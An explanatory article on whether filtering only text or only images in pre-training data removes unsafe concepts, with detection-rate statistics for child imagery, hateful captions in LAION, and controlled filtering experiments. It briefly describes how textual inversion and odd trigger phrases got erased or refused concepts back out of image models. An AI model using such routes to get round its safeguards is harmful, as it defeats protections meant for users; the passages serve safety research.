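# Does filtering only the text or only the images in pre-training data remove unsafe concepts from a model?

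## What is unimodal filtering, and what would count as removing a concept?

Unimodal filtering means choosing what to remove from an AI model's training data by inspecting only one modality, or kind of data, here mainly text or images. Developers filter because they collect training data from the web, which contains pornography, gore, weapons and recipes for poisons. A concept is a property that an image or text can show or describe, and a model trained without examples of an unsafe concept should have difficulty reproducing it. But many current models learn from both text and images. A filter that checks only captions can leave a concept in the images, and Aerni, Swanson and colleagues warn in *Modal Aphasia* (2025) that the model may still learn it from them.

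Large models begin with pre-training, a long pass over general data. On text, they usually learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) cites a language model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) trained on 15 trillion tokens. Learning some chemistry helps a model predict the next line of a chemistry forum, so the content of the training text matters for safety.

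Image training data starts as pairs of pictures and captions. Most web captions began as alt-text, the short description that a page attaches to an image, and many describe the picture badly or not at all. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) describe how they reduced 2.9 billion raw pairs to an open dataset of 103.8 million. Most of the filtering was for resolution, aesthetics and duplicates. For safety, they dropped images missing from a vetted edition of LAION, a large web collection, and then discarded any image flagged by at least one of three classifiers for "not safe for work" (NSFW) content. These two steps removed about 2.5 million images, roughly 2% of the pool at that stage. After that, captioning models wrote new descriptions of the remaining images.

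Other developers use simpler rules. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) keeps images with a supplied NSFW score below 0.2, a threshold that over 90% of the source dataset meets. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (2026) mentions removing NSFW prompts, a text-side check, as one of the filters applied to the public datasets used for its 137 million pairs.

### Four kinds of model

Contrastive models learn to match pictures with captions. The best known is CLIP, and Bordes, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling*, describe its training on 400 million pairs from the web. One network turns each image into a vector (a list of numbers) and another does the same for each caption. Training pulls the two vectors of a true pair together and pushes mismatched ones apart. For image $i$ in a batch of $N$ pairs, with image vector $u_i$ and caption vectors $v_1,\dots,v_N$, training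 minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_i,v_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_i,v_k)/\tau}}$$

where sim measures how nearly two vectors point the same way and $\tau$ sets how heavily near misses count. CLIP draws nothing and writes nothing. It learns which words go with which sights, and its two halves turn up as parts of other systems.

Text-to-image models generate a picture from a written prompt. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) divide the Stable Diffusion design into three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, an autoencoder converts images to and from a compressed form, and a denoising network turns random noise into a compressed image that fits the prompt. Training all three from scratch is expensive, so developers usually train only the denoising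 network and freeze the other two, which have already been trained. The generator that Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) train in *No Safe Dose* also uses a frozen text encoder, T5-Gemma, with 2 billion parameters. So even if a developer deletes every picture of a pistol from the image-caption data, the encoder will still place "pistol" close to "revolver" and "holster", because it learned those words from other data.

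Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. Many consist of a finished language model with an image encoder attached. According to Bordes and colleagues, MiniGPT-4's developers took an existing image encoder and an existing language model, Vicuna, and trained only a thin layer that translates between them. The first round of training used around 5 million image-text pairs and took about ten hours on four processors. Filtering firearms out of those pairs would not remove what Vicuna had already learned about firearms from text.

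Unified multimodal models read and produce both text and images. Chameleon, an early example from Meta, converts images into tokens, as it does words, so that one network can predict either. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) distinguishes this design from two looser ones. In one, a single network handles both modalities but generates images by denoising. In the other, the internal states of a vision-language model feed a separate image generator. A unified model may learn from several streams at once. For example, the experiments in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) mix plain text, images that the model must describe, and descriptions that it must draw. A concept can enter through any of these streams, so a one-modality filter has more ways to fail here than in the other designs.

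### One pair, two filters

Suppose a developer wants no firearms in the training data, and the collection contains a photograph of a rifle captioned "my weekend purchase". An image filter that recognises rifles flags the pair, but a caption filter that looks for "gun", "rifle" and "pistol" lets it through. With a photograph of a garden shed captioned "where grandad kept his rifle", the caption filter flags the pair and the image filter lets it through. Caption filters also raise false alarms. Creţu and colleagues point out that a search for "brat", as a synonym for child, will match "celebration".

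Suppose next that one filter has flagged the rifle pair. In whole-pair removal, the developer discards both the image and its caption, even though the unimodal filter inspected only one of them. Friedrich and colleagues use an image classifier to sort 7.94 million images into safe and unsafe, and for their cleanest training set they remove every image it labels unsafe, along with its caption. Creţu and colleagues also discard whole pairs, but they compare detectors that inspect the image, the caption, or both.

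One-sided removal takes a concept out of one modality or training stream while another still contains it. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tests this with computer-rendered scenes of coloured shapes. Each scene yields a drawing task, a caption and a set of questions with answers. The researchers delete every example that mentions a concept such as yellow from the drawing stream but keep it in the captions and questions, or the other way round. They compare the resulting model with a baseline trained on data that includes yellow in every stream and a control trained without any examples of yellow.

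Whole-pair removal tests whether a model can recover a concept from examples the filter missed or from related material, while one-sided removal tests whether knowledge transfers between text and images. In practice, removing whole pairs from one dataset can still be one-sided across the finished system. For example, removing rifles from a text-to-image model's picture data leaves the concept in its frozen text encoder.

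Recaptioning can also give an accurate label to an unsafe image that a caption filter missed. For example, the filter might pass an image captioned "my weekend purchase", which a captioning model then relabels "a bolt-action rifle on a kitchen table". The image and its new caption will stay in the training data unless the developer checks the new captions too. Aubin and colleagues avoid this problem by filtering on the images before they recaption.

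### Concept filtering, formally

Creţu and colleagues give the clearest definition. A concept $c$ consists of a yes-or-no property and a labelling function $L_c$, which maps an image $x$ to True if the image depicts something with that property and to False otherwise. Let the dataset $D$ be a collection of pairs $(x,t)$, each an image with its caption, and let $C'$ be the set of concepts to filter. The pairs to delete are

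$$D_{C'} = \{(x,t)\in D : L_c(x)=\text{True for some } c\in C'\}$$

and the filtered dataset is what remains, $D\setminus D_{C'}$. The function here reads images and the deletion takes whole pairs. Nothing stops one from defining a labelling function on text in the same manner, with "describes" in place of "depicts".

Nobody has $L_c$ for a billion images, because people would have to label them. Developers instead use an automatic detector $F$ and train on $D\setminus\{(x,t): F(x,t)=\text{True}\}$. An image filter is an $F$ that ignores $t$, and a caption filter is one that ignores $x$. For the rifle pair, $L_{\text{firearm}}$ is True but the caption filter's $F$ is False, so the pair stays in the dataset. The detection rate of $F$ is the share of truly unsafe items that it catches. Any claim that a dataset is perfectly clean also relies on a detector that can miss unsafe items. Friedrich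 and colleagues define a dataset's contamination rate as the fraction of images that their classifier flags, so a dataset with a rate of 0% may still contain unsafe images that the classifier missed.

Choosing which property to filter on is harder than the notation makes it look. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) uses Spiderman as an example. Deleting only the copyrighted Spiderman images would be too narrow, because photographs of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes would remain. A filter that removed everything to do with comic books, spiders, red, blue and the human form would be far too broad. The filtered concept can also differ from the one the developer wants to keep out of the model's output. Creţu and colleagues filter out images of children to hinder the generation of child sexual abuse imagery, because a model trained on separate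 images of children and adult sexual content may be able to combine them.

### Memorisation and generalisation

A model can produce an output through memorisation, which is storing particular examples or facts, or through generalisation, which is learning a pattern that also covers cases outside the data. Morris and colleagues give the case of a training example that states the value of 2 to the power of 100. A model that later prints the right number may have stored that line, or it may be able to multiply. They measured the storage capacity of GPT-style language models at about 3.6 bits per parameter and found that once a dataset exceeds that capacity, models memorise less of it and rely more on reusable patterns. Image generators tend to generalise early in training. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) finds that they produce new images consistent with the data before they start copying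 it, and *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) likewise finds that they need less training to produce good images than to start copying. Deleting an example before training prevents the model from memorising it, but the model may still produce the same content by generalising. Bogen and colleagues note that a model could produce a deleted phone number merely from having learned what phone numbers look like.

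### Three tests of removal

Removing data is therefore different from removing a concept, and showing that a concept has been removed requires testing the finished model. Three tests are in use, and they differ a lot in strictness.

The weakest test is the name test, which a model passes if it fails to produce the concept when a user asks for it by its ordinary name. Models pass it easily, sometimes while they can still produce the concept. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) examined methods that edit a finished image generator to erase a concept. After one of them, UCE, a classifier recognised the erased concept in only 4.4% of images drawn from a plain prompt. The researchers then used textual inversion, which searches for an artificial input that makes the model draw the target. Recognition rose to 71.2%, so the model had lost the link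 between the word and the picture but kept most of its ability to draw the concept.

That search is an instance of the any-route test, under which the model must fail to produce the concept whether the request is a synonym, a code word, an optimised input, or a picture with a piece missing. Incomplete pictures can catch models that withstand the other requests. The Task Vector method held recognition to 6.2% under textual inversion, yet the edited model could still fill in a masked part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* recognisably. Nobody can try every possible input, so a pass is always provisional. In these experiments, robustness also came with lower accuracy on unrelated concepts. Gradient ascent, which trains the model directly against the concept, kept recognition at 0.6% under textual inversion, but its accuracy on unrelated concepts was 52.2%, against 75.0% for UCE.

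The any-route test also distinguishes a missing concept from a refused one, which the model has learned but declines to produce. Aerni and colleagues tested a harmless example in Janus-Pro, a unified model. They taught it to draw feet in response to the odd phrase "secondary balance units", then trained it to refuse requests for feet. It refused 89% of requests in ordinary words but only 24% of those that used the odd phrase. When they started image generation directly, so that the model could not decline in text, it still drew feet. Unlike this kind of refusal training, data filtering is supposed to prevent the model from learning the concept.

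The relearning test is the strictest test for leftover knowledge. A model passes if, when briefly retrained on the concept, it learns it no faster than a model that was never trained on it. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) checked this idea on two small language models, using the birth cities of invented people. One version of each model learned the facts. A second was never trained on the 48 people in question. A third learned the facts and then went through unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge, but with its lower layers frozen so that the facts had to remain in the model. Kaleem scored each test by how well it distinguished the third version from the second, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary questions scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Relearning, measured by retraining on half of the people and testing on the other half, scored between 0.65 and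 0.80.

The same test revealed a difference that inspecting the models' internal states had not. After two standard unlearning methods, simple classifiers reading the larger model's internal states could recover the cities about as poorly as from a model that never learned them, yet the unlearned models relearned the cities much faster than that model did. These were tiny models and one-word facts, and results for image generators are more mixed. *UNO* (2025) retrained unlearned generators on 20 examples. They recovered the forgotten attribute more readily than a model retrained without that attribute on celebrity faces, but less readily on handwritten digits.

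For data filtering, the relearning and any-route tests can give different results. If a filter catches every example of a concept and no other part of the system has been exposed to it, the filtered model is identical to the comparison model, which was never trained on the concept, so it passes the relearning test by definition. It may still fail the any-route test by assembling the concept from harmless parts. Passing the relearning test also does not mean that relearning is slow, since the comparison model might learn the concept in minutes.

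## How much unsafe material does a one-modality filter miss?

The share of unsafe material a filter misses depends on the concept, the dataset and the modality the filter inspects. In Creţu and colleagues' benchmark of images of children, the best caption filter missed 41% of the images, the best image filter missed 12%, and the best combination of the two missed 6%. Those figures are for a concept visible in the picture. When the harm is in the caption, as with racist text beside an ordinary photograph, an image filter can miss most of it, however accurately it classifies images.

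### Hateful captions beside ordinary images

The evidence on hateful text comes from an audit by Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*. They examined the captions in two editions of the LAION web collection, one with 400 million pairs and one with over 2 billion English pairs. In the larger edition, each image came with an NSFW score from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). The classifier that produced the score saw only the image, in the form of its CLIP vector. LAION's developers reported 96.1% accuracy on 3,000 hand-labelled images and recommended a cut-off of 0.5. (Accuracy is not the detection rate: if most test images are safe, a classifier can miss many unsafe ones and still be right most of the time.)

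Birhane and colleagues checked whether discarding the high-scoring images would also remove hateful text. They sampled 12.8 million captions from the larger edition and ran them through pysentimiento, an open-source text classifier trained to recognise misogyny and racism. It separately estimates how likely each caption is to be hateful, to target particular people and to be aggressive. The images' NSFW scores correlated only weakly with these estimates, at 0.227 for hateful, 0.215 for targeted and 0.076 for aggressive, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

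Among images that scored 0.5 or more for NSFW content, pysentimiento rated 6.25% of captions more likely hateful than not, compared with 0.24% among images below that cut-off. But explicit images are a small part of the dataset, and the rate across the whole sample was about 0.34%. This implies that the image filter would keep roughly two-thirds of the likely hateful captions, or more than 5 million when scaled up to 2.3 billion pairs. A caption filter for hate would also miss most of the explicit images, since 91% of them had captions with a hate probability of 0.25 or less.

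The main reason is that the image classifier was built to find explicit pictures, and the text classifier to find racism and misogyny. Birhane and colleagues found captions about sexual violence against women beside inoffensive images. A better image classifier would not catch these pairs, because the images contain nothing to detect.

The exact rates may be off because they come from a classifier's scores rather than human labels. One caption, a headline claiming that Biden's spending would go to "illegal immigrants", received a hate score of 0.902 from pysentimiento, though some readers would call it hostile politics rather than hate speech. This problem affects the comparison between the two editions less, because the same tool scored both. The rate of flagged captions rose from 0.298% in the smaller edition to 0.344% in the larger one.

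### Filtering since the audit

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the full collection of 5.8 billion pairs, contained 1,008 links to suspected child sexual abuse material that the original filters had missed. LAION (2024), the non-profit that publishes the dataset, withdrew it and released a revised version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. Child-protection organisations supplied lists of hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file or a link, and LAION removed 2,236 matching links without anyone having to open them. This method finds only material that the organisations already know about, and LAION concluded that automatic filters alone were not reliable enough to keep such material out.

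Re-LAION comes in two editions. For the "research" edition, LAION dropped a pair if its image scored above 0.95 for NSFW content and keyword filters also flagged its text. This removed 65 million pairs, or 1.1%. For "research-safe", LAION also dropped every pair whose image scored above 0.45, which brought the total to 176 million, or 3.0%. Neither rule removes a pair because of its caption alone, so most of the hateful captions that Birhane and colleagues found beside ordinary pictures would remain in both editions.

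Aubin and colleagues used the vetted edition, Research-safe, for MONET in 2026. They then removed any image that at least one of three NSFW classifiers flagged, which reduces misses but increases false alarms. Many of the images rejected near the cut-off of Bumble, one of the three classifiers, were harmless, with nudity only in sculptures and paintings. As a final check, the researchers took a small set of NSFW images, looked at the 100 most similar images in the dataset and found nothing harmful. This is reassuring about images similar to those examples, but it does not give a detection rate, and the researchers say that the filters do not catch everything.

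All three classifiers check only images, so the gap that the 2023 audit exposed remains in principle, and a hateful caption on an innocuous photograph can pass every safety step. About 82% of MONET's entries keep their original caption beside the new machine-written ones. Developers who train only on the new captions would avoid the original text, so recaptioning is a partial remedy, although its purpose was to improve quality.

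### Counting the missed images

Measuring a detection rate requires a hand-labelled sample. Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*, created one for CC3M, a collection of web images with unusually clean captions. They downloaded the 2,267,817 training images that were still online, used an object detector to find those containing people, and drew 10,000 of these at random. Two of the researchers labelled every image. They agreed that 1,675 showed a child and 8,262 did not, and set aside the 63 they disagreed on. Drawings and statues of children counted, as did children's bodies without a visible face.

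Creţu and colleagues ran more than 20 detectors on this sample and on 2,000 labelled images from LAION-Face, a collection of 50 million images in which software had found a face, of which they could still download 34.3 million. On both datasets, the best caption detector was DeepSeek-V3, a language model that predicted from the caption whether the image showed a child. In the main comparison, the best image detector on CC3M was LLaVA-7B, a vision-language model, and the best on LAION-Face was Amazon Rekognition, which estimates the ages of faces. The combined detectors flagged an image-caption pair if either of two methods flagged it. The false-positive rate is the share of images without a child that a detector flags.

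| Dataset | What the detector reads | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Estimated images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% | 66,000 |
| CC3M | Image | 87.9% | 10.9% | 19,000 |
| CC3M | Both | 93.9% | 35.0% | 9,800 |
| LAION-Face | Caption | 67.5% | 7.0% | 1,330,000 |
| LAION-Face | Image | 86.1% | 7.1% | 568,000 |
| LAION-Face | Both | 92.4% | 13.3% | 310,000 |

The last column follows from the others. About 41.9% of the CC3M images contain people, and 16.9% of those show a child, so the number of images of children is roughly

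$$2{,}267{,}817 \times 0.419 \times 0.169 \approx 160{,}600.$$

The caption detector misses 41.2% of them, or about 66,000. The image detector misses 12.1%, or about 19,000, and together they miss 6.1%, or about 9,800. For LAION-Face, the starting point is 11.9% of the 34.3 million downloaded images, or about 4.1 million.

These estimates assume that the rates in the labelled sample hold for the whole dataset. That is reasonable for CC3M, because the sample was random and fairly large. Sampling error alone gives the estimate of 9,800 a range of about 8,000 to 12,000. The count also leaves out any child in an image where the object detector found no person, so Creţu and colleagues treat it as a minimum. The LAION-Face figures are less certain because they rest on only 237 images of children.

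Catching slightly more images of children meant discarding many more harmless ones. Given both the image and its caption, LLaVA detected 89.8% of the CC3M images of children, with a false-positive rate of 13.0%. Adding a list of 556 child-related words, matched anywhere in the caption, raised detection to 93.9% but false positives to 35.0%. Among CC3M images of people, the word list discarded about 26 more harmless images for every additional image of a child. The whole filter removed 27.2% of CC3M, and about three-quarters of the removed images did not show a child.

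Running the best detector on all the downloaded LAION-Face images would have taken an estimated 11,920 days and $23,400, so Creţu and colleagues used a cheaper one that caught 87.3% of images of children. They estimate that it left 518,776 such images in the data they later used to train an image generator. If 7% of 2.3 billion images showed children, the same share as in CC3M, even the best detection rate of 93.9% would miss about 10 million.

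Results also depend heavily on the test. Creţu and colleagues discuss a concurrent evaluation by Caetano and colleagues in which a vision-language model detected 99.0% of images of children. That test left out many of the hard cases because it did not count drawings or other fictional depictions and included only images whose captions contained words such as "children" or "family".

### Why captions and images fail

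Many captions never mention the concept a filter is meant to remove. Kireev and colleagues found children in an image captioned "athletes racing during the national trials at stadium" and in a beach image whose caption described a stranded humpback whale. People caption what they think is interesting about a picture, which may not be what a safety filter needs to detect. The word "child" or "children" appeared in the captions of only 10.6% of the images of children in CC3M and 5.5% of those in LAION-Face.

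Longer word lists help but still miss most images of children. A list of 211 terms caught 39.5% on CC3M and 28.3% on LAION-Face. A language model can infer more than a list can if the developer asks the right question. When Kireev and colleagues asked DeepSeek whether a caption referred to a child, it caught 45.9% of the images. Creţu and colleagues asked whether the image was more likely than not to contain a child, and the rate on the same sample rose to 58.6%, before they asked for any explanation. Captions can also cause false positives. DeepSeek wrongly flagged one about a loft "with twins", which probably meant beds.

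DeepSeek did better on LAION-Face's messier captions than on CC3M's cleaner ones (67.5% against 58.8%), although Kireev and colleagues had expected their CC3M results to be an upper bound for caption-based detection. One possible reason is that CC3M's developers replaced names with general words, such as "actor" for "Harrison Ford", which removed clues a language model could have used. The two datasets also contain different kinds of images, so the comparison cannot show whether cleaner captions make detection easier.

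Some people hide the concept on purpose. Aerni and colleagues mention online forums that use code words for harmful topics, and a word list catches only the codes its developer knows. Other languages are a larger gap. Only about 40% of LAION-5B's captions are in its English portion. The rest are in other languages or, like many place and product names, have no identifiable language. Creţu and colleagues tested only English captions, so their detection rates do not apply to the other 60%. Pysentimiento also handles Spanish, Portuguese and Italian, but Birhane and colleagues estimate that these languages make up only about a sixth of the multilingual portion.

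Image detectors can miss children whose faces are turned away, cropped out, very small or drawn. On the CC3M sample, Amazon Rekognition found no face in 15.5% of the images of children. Kireev and colleagues raised its detection rate to at most 84.5% by treating older-looking faces as possible children, but at that setting it also flagged 72.1% of the images without a child. LLaVA did better on CC3M because it can use the whole scene. Rekognition did better on LAION-Face, where every image had already passed a face detector. A developer choosing a filter from the LAION-Face results alone would pick Rekognition, which does much worse on ordinary web images.

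Text and image filters each catch some material that the other misses. In Kireev and colleagues' original test, which paired DeepSeek with Amazon Rekognition, both detectors flagged 34.7% of the images of children, only the image detector flagged 29.4%, and only the caption detector flagged 11.2%. Flagging a pair when either detector fires thus catches 75.3%. Requiring both to fire, as the Re-LAION research edition does for its own target, would catch 34.7%, fewer than either detector catches alone.

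But the detectors' failures also overlap, and both missed the same 24.7% of the images. If their misses had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 19% (54.1% of 35.9%). A child who appears small in the background is hard for software to detect, and the caption writer also had little reason to mention them. Multiplying the two miss rates therefore underestimates how much a combined filter misses. The same caution applies to MONET's three classifiers, which may well miss many of the same images because they all analyze the same pixels.

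### Pairs that are harmful only in combination

A pair can also be unsafe when neither the image nor the text is unsafe on its own. A photograph of worshippers outside a mosque is harmless, and so is the caption "time to call pest control", but together they are hateful. Many hateful memes work this way. The labelling function from the previous section, $L_c(x)$, cannot represent such a concept because it takes only the image as input. The label has to depend on both the image and the text, as $L_c(x,t)$.

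Running an image filter and a caption filter side by side still misses a pair that is unsafe only in combination, such as a picture of worshippers with a caption about pest control, because both filters let the pair through if each judges its own half correctly. A unimodal filter could catch it only by discarding every picture of worshippers or every mention of pest control. Birhane and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they could find no joint image-text detector general enough to filter a dataset like LAION, although researchers had built some for memes and cyberbullying.

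Most of the evidence on such pairs comes from safety tests for vision-language models, but in many of those tests the text alone reveals the harm. In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined four benchmarks of harmful image-and-question pairs. They used a safety classifier to judge each pair as a whole and then the question alone. In SafeBench, it flagged 54.8% of the pairs as harmful when it saw both the image and the question, and 54.4% when it saw only the question. The gap was under one percentage point in all four benchmarks, so a text filter would have caught nearly everything that the classifier caught with the image.

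Hu and colleagues then built a harder set of 2,241 pairs by rewriting the questions until they were harmless on their own. One pair shows drugs and syringes and asks about getting fast results with "this equipment". In the paper's main comparison, no model gave safe responses to more than 27% of the pairs, even after extra safety training. A text filter would miss these pairs, but many of the images are plainly unsafe and an image filter could catch them. *SIUO*, a benchmark described in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), covers the stricter case, in which the text and the image are each safe but together can lead to an unsafe output.

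Newer tests can have the same weakness as the old ones. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) audits public benchmarks in which risk is supposed to depend on the image and request together. The researchers trained simple classifiers on only one of the two and measured the chance that a classifier ranks a random unsafe example above a random safe one, where 0.5 is guessing. Classifiers that saw only the image scored 0.88 to 0.90 on two benchmarks. On another, which pairs the same photographs with harmless and harmful requests, a classifier that saw the request with a blank grey canvas in place of the photograph scored 0.96 to 0.98. A one-modality filter could score well on these benchmarks by learning the habits of the people who wrote them, which would not show that it works on web data.

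Some models understand images less well than text, which can also cause failures on combined inputs. *MSTS* (2025) describes 400 image-and-text prompts and text-only versions of them. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the prompts in either form, but a smaller model, MiniCPM-2.6, was safer with the text version. A model that understands images less well than text would make a poor joint filter.

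It is still unclear how often these pairs occur in training data, because the benchmarks use requests written for testing, not captions collected from the web. A filter can at least read the image and caption together. When Creţu and colleagues gave LLaVA the captions as well as the images, its detection rate for children rose by 1.9 points on CC3M and 5.5 on LAION-Face. But a child is visible in the image whatever the caption says, so these gains don't measure how well LLaVA would recognise harm that exists only in the combination of image and caption.

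## If unsafe images are removed, can the model still draw unsafe pictures?

A text-to-image model can still draw unsafe pictures after its developer removes every training image that a filter flags, but it draws fewer of them. The best evidence comes from Friedrich and colleagues, who trained the same model on seven datasets with different shares of unsafe images. Even with no flagged images in the training data, 16.6% of outputs were unsafe on a test in which nine out of ten prompts invited unsafe content. Stable Diffusion 2, a public model whose developer had filtered out explicit images, is an earlier and less controlled case.

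### Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion models in August 2022, after training them on LAION images with little filtering. Version 2.0 followed in November. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* describes the new training set's cut-off, 0.1 on LAION's NSFW score, as conservative, but says only that it would "partially mitigate" the problem of explicit material. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) points out that the filtering did not extend to the frozen text encoder.

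*Safe Latent Diffusion* also compared versions 1.4 and 2.0 on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts written by real users. These prompts often lead to inappropriate images, although only 1.5% contain toxic language. The researchers generated ten images per prompt and counted an image as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flagged it. NudeNet looked for exposed genitalia, and Q16 looked for disturbing content in general. For prompts in the sexual category, the share of flagged images fell from 35% in version 1.4 to 29% in version 2.0. Across all seven categories, the share went from 39% to 40%, which is unsurprising for a filter aimed at pornography. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023) ran the same test and found a drop from 29% to 23% in the sexual category.

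These figures probably understate what the filter did. Q16 flags many harmless images, and images without nudity can still count as unsafe. When *Safe Latent Diffusion* used prompts that named a country followed by "body", such as "Japanese body", the share of nude images fell from 36% to 12%. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) found that version 2.0 could still draw nudity, but a manual check showed about 60% less male genitalia than in version 1.4. Nudity detectors also make mistakes. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) measured one detector's accuracy at 75% to 78% and found that it missed 11.9% of generated nudes that people could easily recognise.

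The filter seems to have had a larger effect on what people used the model for. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, searched Civitai, a site where users share adapted image models and the pictures they make with them. Three explicit search terms returned 128 results for version 2.x, compared with at least 179,345 for version 1.x and over 300,000 for SDXL, which Stability AI released in July 2023. Users had uploaded 186 adapted versions of 2.x tagged NSFW, compared with 37,075 such versions of 1.x.

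Much of that gap exists because few people adapted version 2.x at all. It had 0.20 NSFW adapted versions for every harmless one, compared with 0.49 for version 1.x, a drop of about 60%. The filter may also have caused some of version 2.x's general unpopularity. Some users said on Reddit that people had abandoned the model because it could not make explicit images. It was also worse at drawing people, because the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). The company loosened the filter for version 2.1 to reduce false positives. In Brack and colleagues' test, version 2.1 had a rate of 22% in the sexual category, almost the same as version 2.0.

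None of this isolates the effect of filtering. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* also announced a new text encoder and a training set selected for attractive images, and either could have changed how often the model drew nudity.

### A controlled experiment

Friedrich and colleagues changed only the training data. They started with 7.94 million captioned pictures, all made by other image generators. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to check images against a safety policy, flagged about 96,000 (1.2%) of them. Its nine categories include nudity, violence, weapons, self-harm and hate.

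The researchers built seven datasets from this collection. To raise the share of unsafe images above 1.2% at full size, they added copies of the flagged ones. They then trained a generator with 1.2 billion parameters on each dataset, using the same settings and 100,000 steps each time. Each model drew one picture for each of 10,000 prompts. Of these, 1,000 were ordinary requests and 9,000 were adversarial, meaning they were intended to elicit unsafe images, with 1,000 for each category. Many of the adversarial prompts came from sites such as Civitai, so they resemble what some users ask for. The researchers used LlavaGuard to judge the outputs.

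| Training images | Flagged as unsafe | Unsafe share | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Adversarial prompts | Ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 8.24 million | 412,000 | 5.0% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% | 23.8% | 0.6% |
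| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% | 29.0% | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% | 26.0% | 1.4% |

At full size, more unsafe training images meant more unsafe outputs, but the increase levelled off. Raising the share of unsafe training images from 0% to 1.2% added 4 percentage points to the rate of unsafe outputs, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% added less than 1. Three other classifiers (LlamaGuard-3, ShieldGemma 2 and Stable Diffusion's own safety checker) showed a similar pattern on the same pictures, but the rates differed. For the model trained on no flagged images, their rates ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%, so 16.6% is one classifier's estimate under one policy.

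The whole increase came from adversarial prompts. On ordinary prompts, about 1% of each model's pictures were flagged as unsafe, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to classifier noise. With only 1,000 ordinary prompts and 5 to 15 flagged pictures per model, the experiment could not have detected a small difference. But it suggests that filtering mainly affects people who are looking for unsafe pictures.

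This split also undermines the 17-fold amplification that Friedrich and colleagues report, from 1.2% unsafe training images to 20.6% unsafe outputs. The prompts behind the 20.6% mostly asked for unsafe content, so a test with fewer adversarial prompts would give a smaller ratio. On ordinary prompts alone, 0.9% of the same model's outputs were unsafe, so there was no amplification. The 4-point difference between the filtered and unfiltered models is a better measure of what the flagged images contributed.

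That difference remained when the researchers repeated the training. They trained five models on the 0% dataset and five on the 1.2% dataset, changing only the random seed, and tested each model with five sets of random starting noise. Results averaged 17.7% for the 0% dataset (ranging from 11.4% to 20.1%) and 21.8% for the 1.2% dataset (20.6% to 22.9%). The averages may be slightly off, because the first row in both published grids of results is identical to the first column, which looks like a copying error. The wide range for the 0% dataset matters because Friedrich and colleagues base several later comparisons on a single training run per dataset.

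Filtering did not make the pictures measurably worse. The 0% and 1.2% models had almost the same scores for realism, caption matching and predicted human preference. Stability AI's filtering did make pictures worse, probably because it also removed many harmless pictures of people, whereas LlavaGuard removed only 1.2% of the images.

### Share, count and repetition

When datasets are the same size, one with a higher share of unsafe images also has a higher number of them. Comparing such datasets therefore cannot show whether the share or the number matters, so Friedrich and colleagues also varied the dataset size.

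They first held the share of unsafe images at 1.2% and reduced the dataset from 7.94 million images to 1 million. The number of unsafe images fell from 96,000 to about 12,000, but the rate of unsafe outputs barely changed (20.6% and 21.5%). Then they put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a dataset of 1 million, which raised the share to 9.6%. The rate rose to 26.2%, close to the 26.4% for the full-size dataset with the same share. The model trained on 100,000 images had a somewhat higher rate than its 1.2% share would predict, perhaps because it had too little variety to learn from.

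Models trained on a larger share of unsafe images also saw such images more times. Every model saw 25.6 million images during training (100,000 steps of 256), counting repeats, so a model trained on a 1.2% share saw unsafe images about 310,000 times, and one trained on a 9.6% share saw them about 2.5 million times. To separate share from repetition, the researchers trained another model on a dataset with a 0.6% share for 200,000 steps. By the end, it had seen unsafe images about as often as the 1.2% model had after 100,000 steps. Its rate was 18.8%, compared with 20.0% for the 1.2% model on the same 4,000 prompts, a gap small enough to be chance. More convincingly, its rate stayed between 18.0% and 18.9% during the second half of the run, while the number of unsafe images seen doubled.

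The 0.6% dataset also shows what a filter with a 50% detection rate would achieve, since it contains half of the flagged images. On those 4,000 prompts, removing the first half lowered the rate from 20.0% to 18.4%, and removing the second half lowered it to 15.6%. So catching half of the unsafe images gave only a little more than a third of the benefit. These are small differences between single runs, but they fit the levelling-off at higher shares. Friedrich and colleagues describe that shape with the curve

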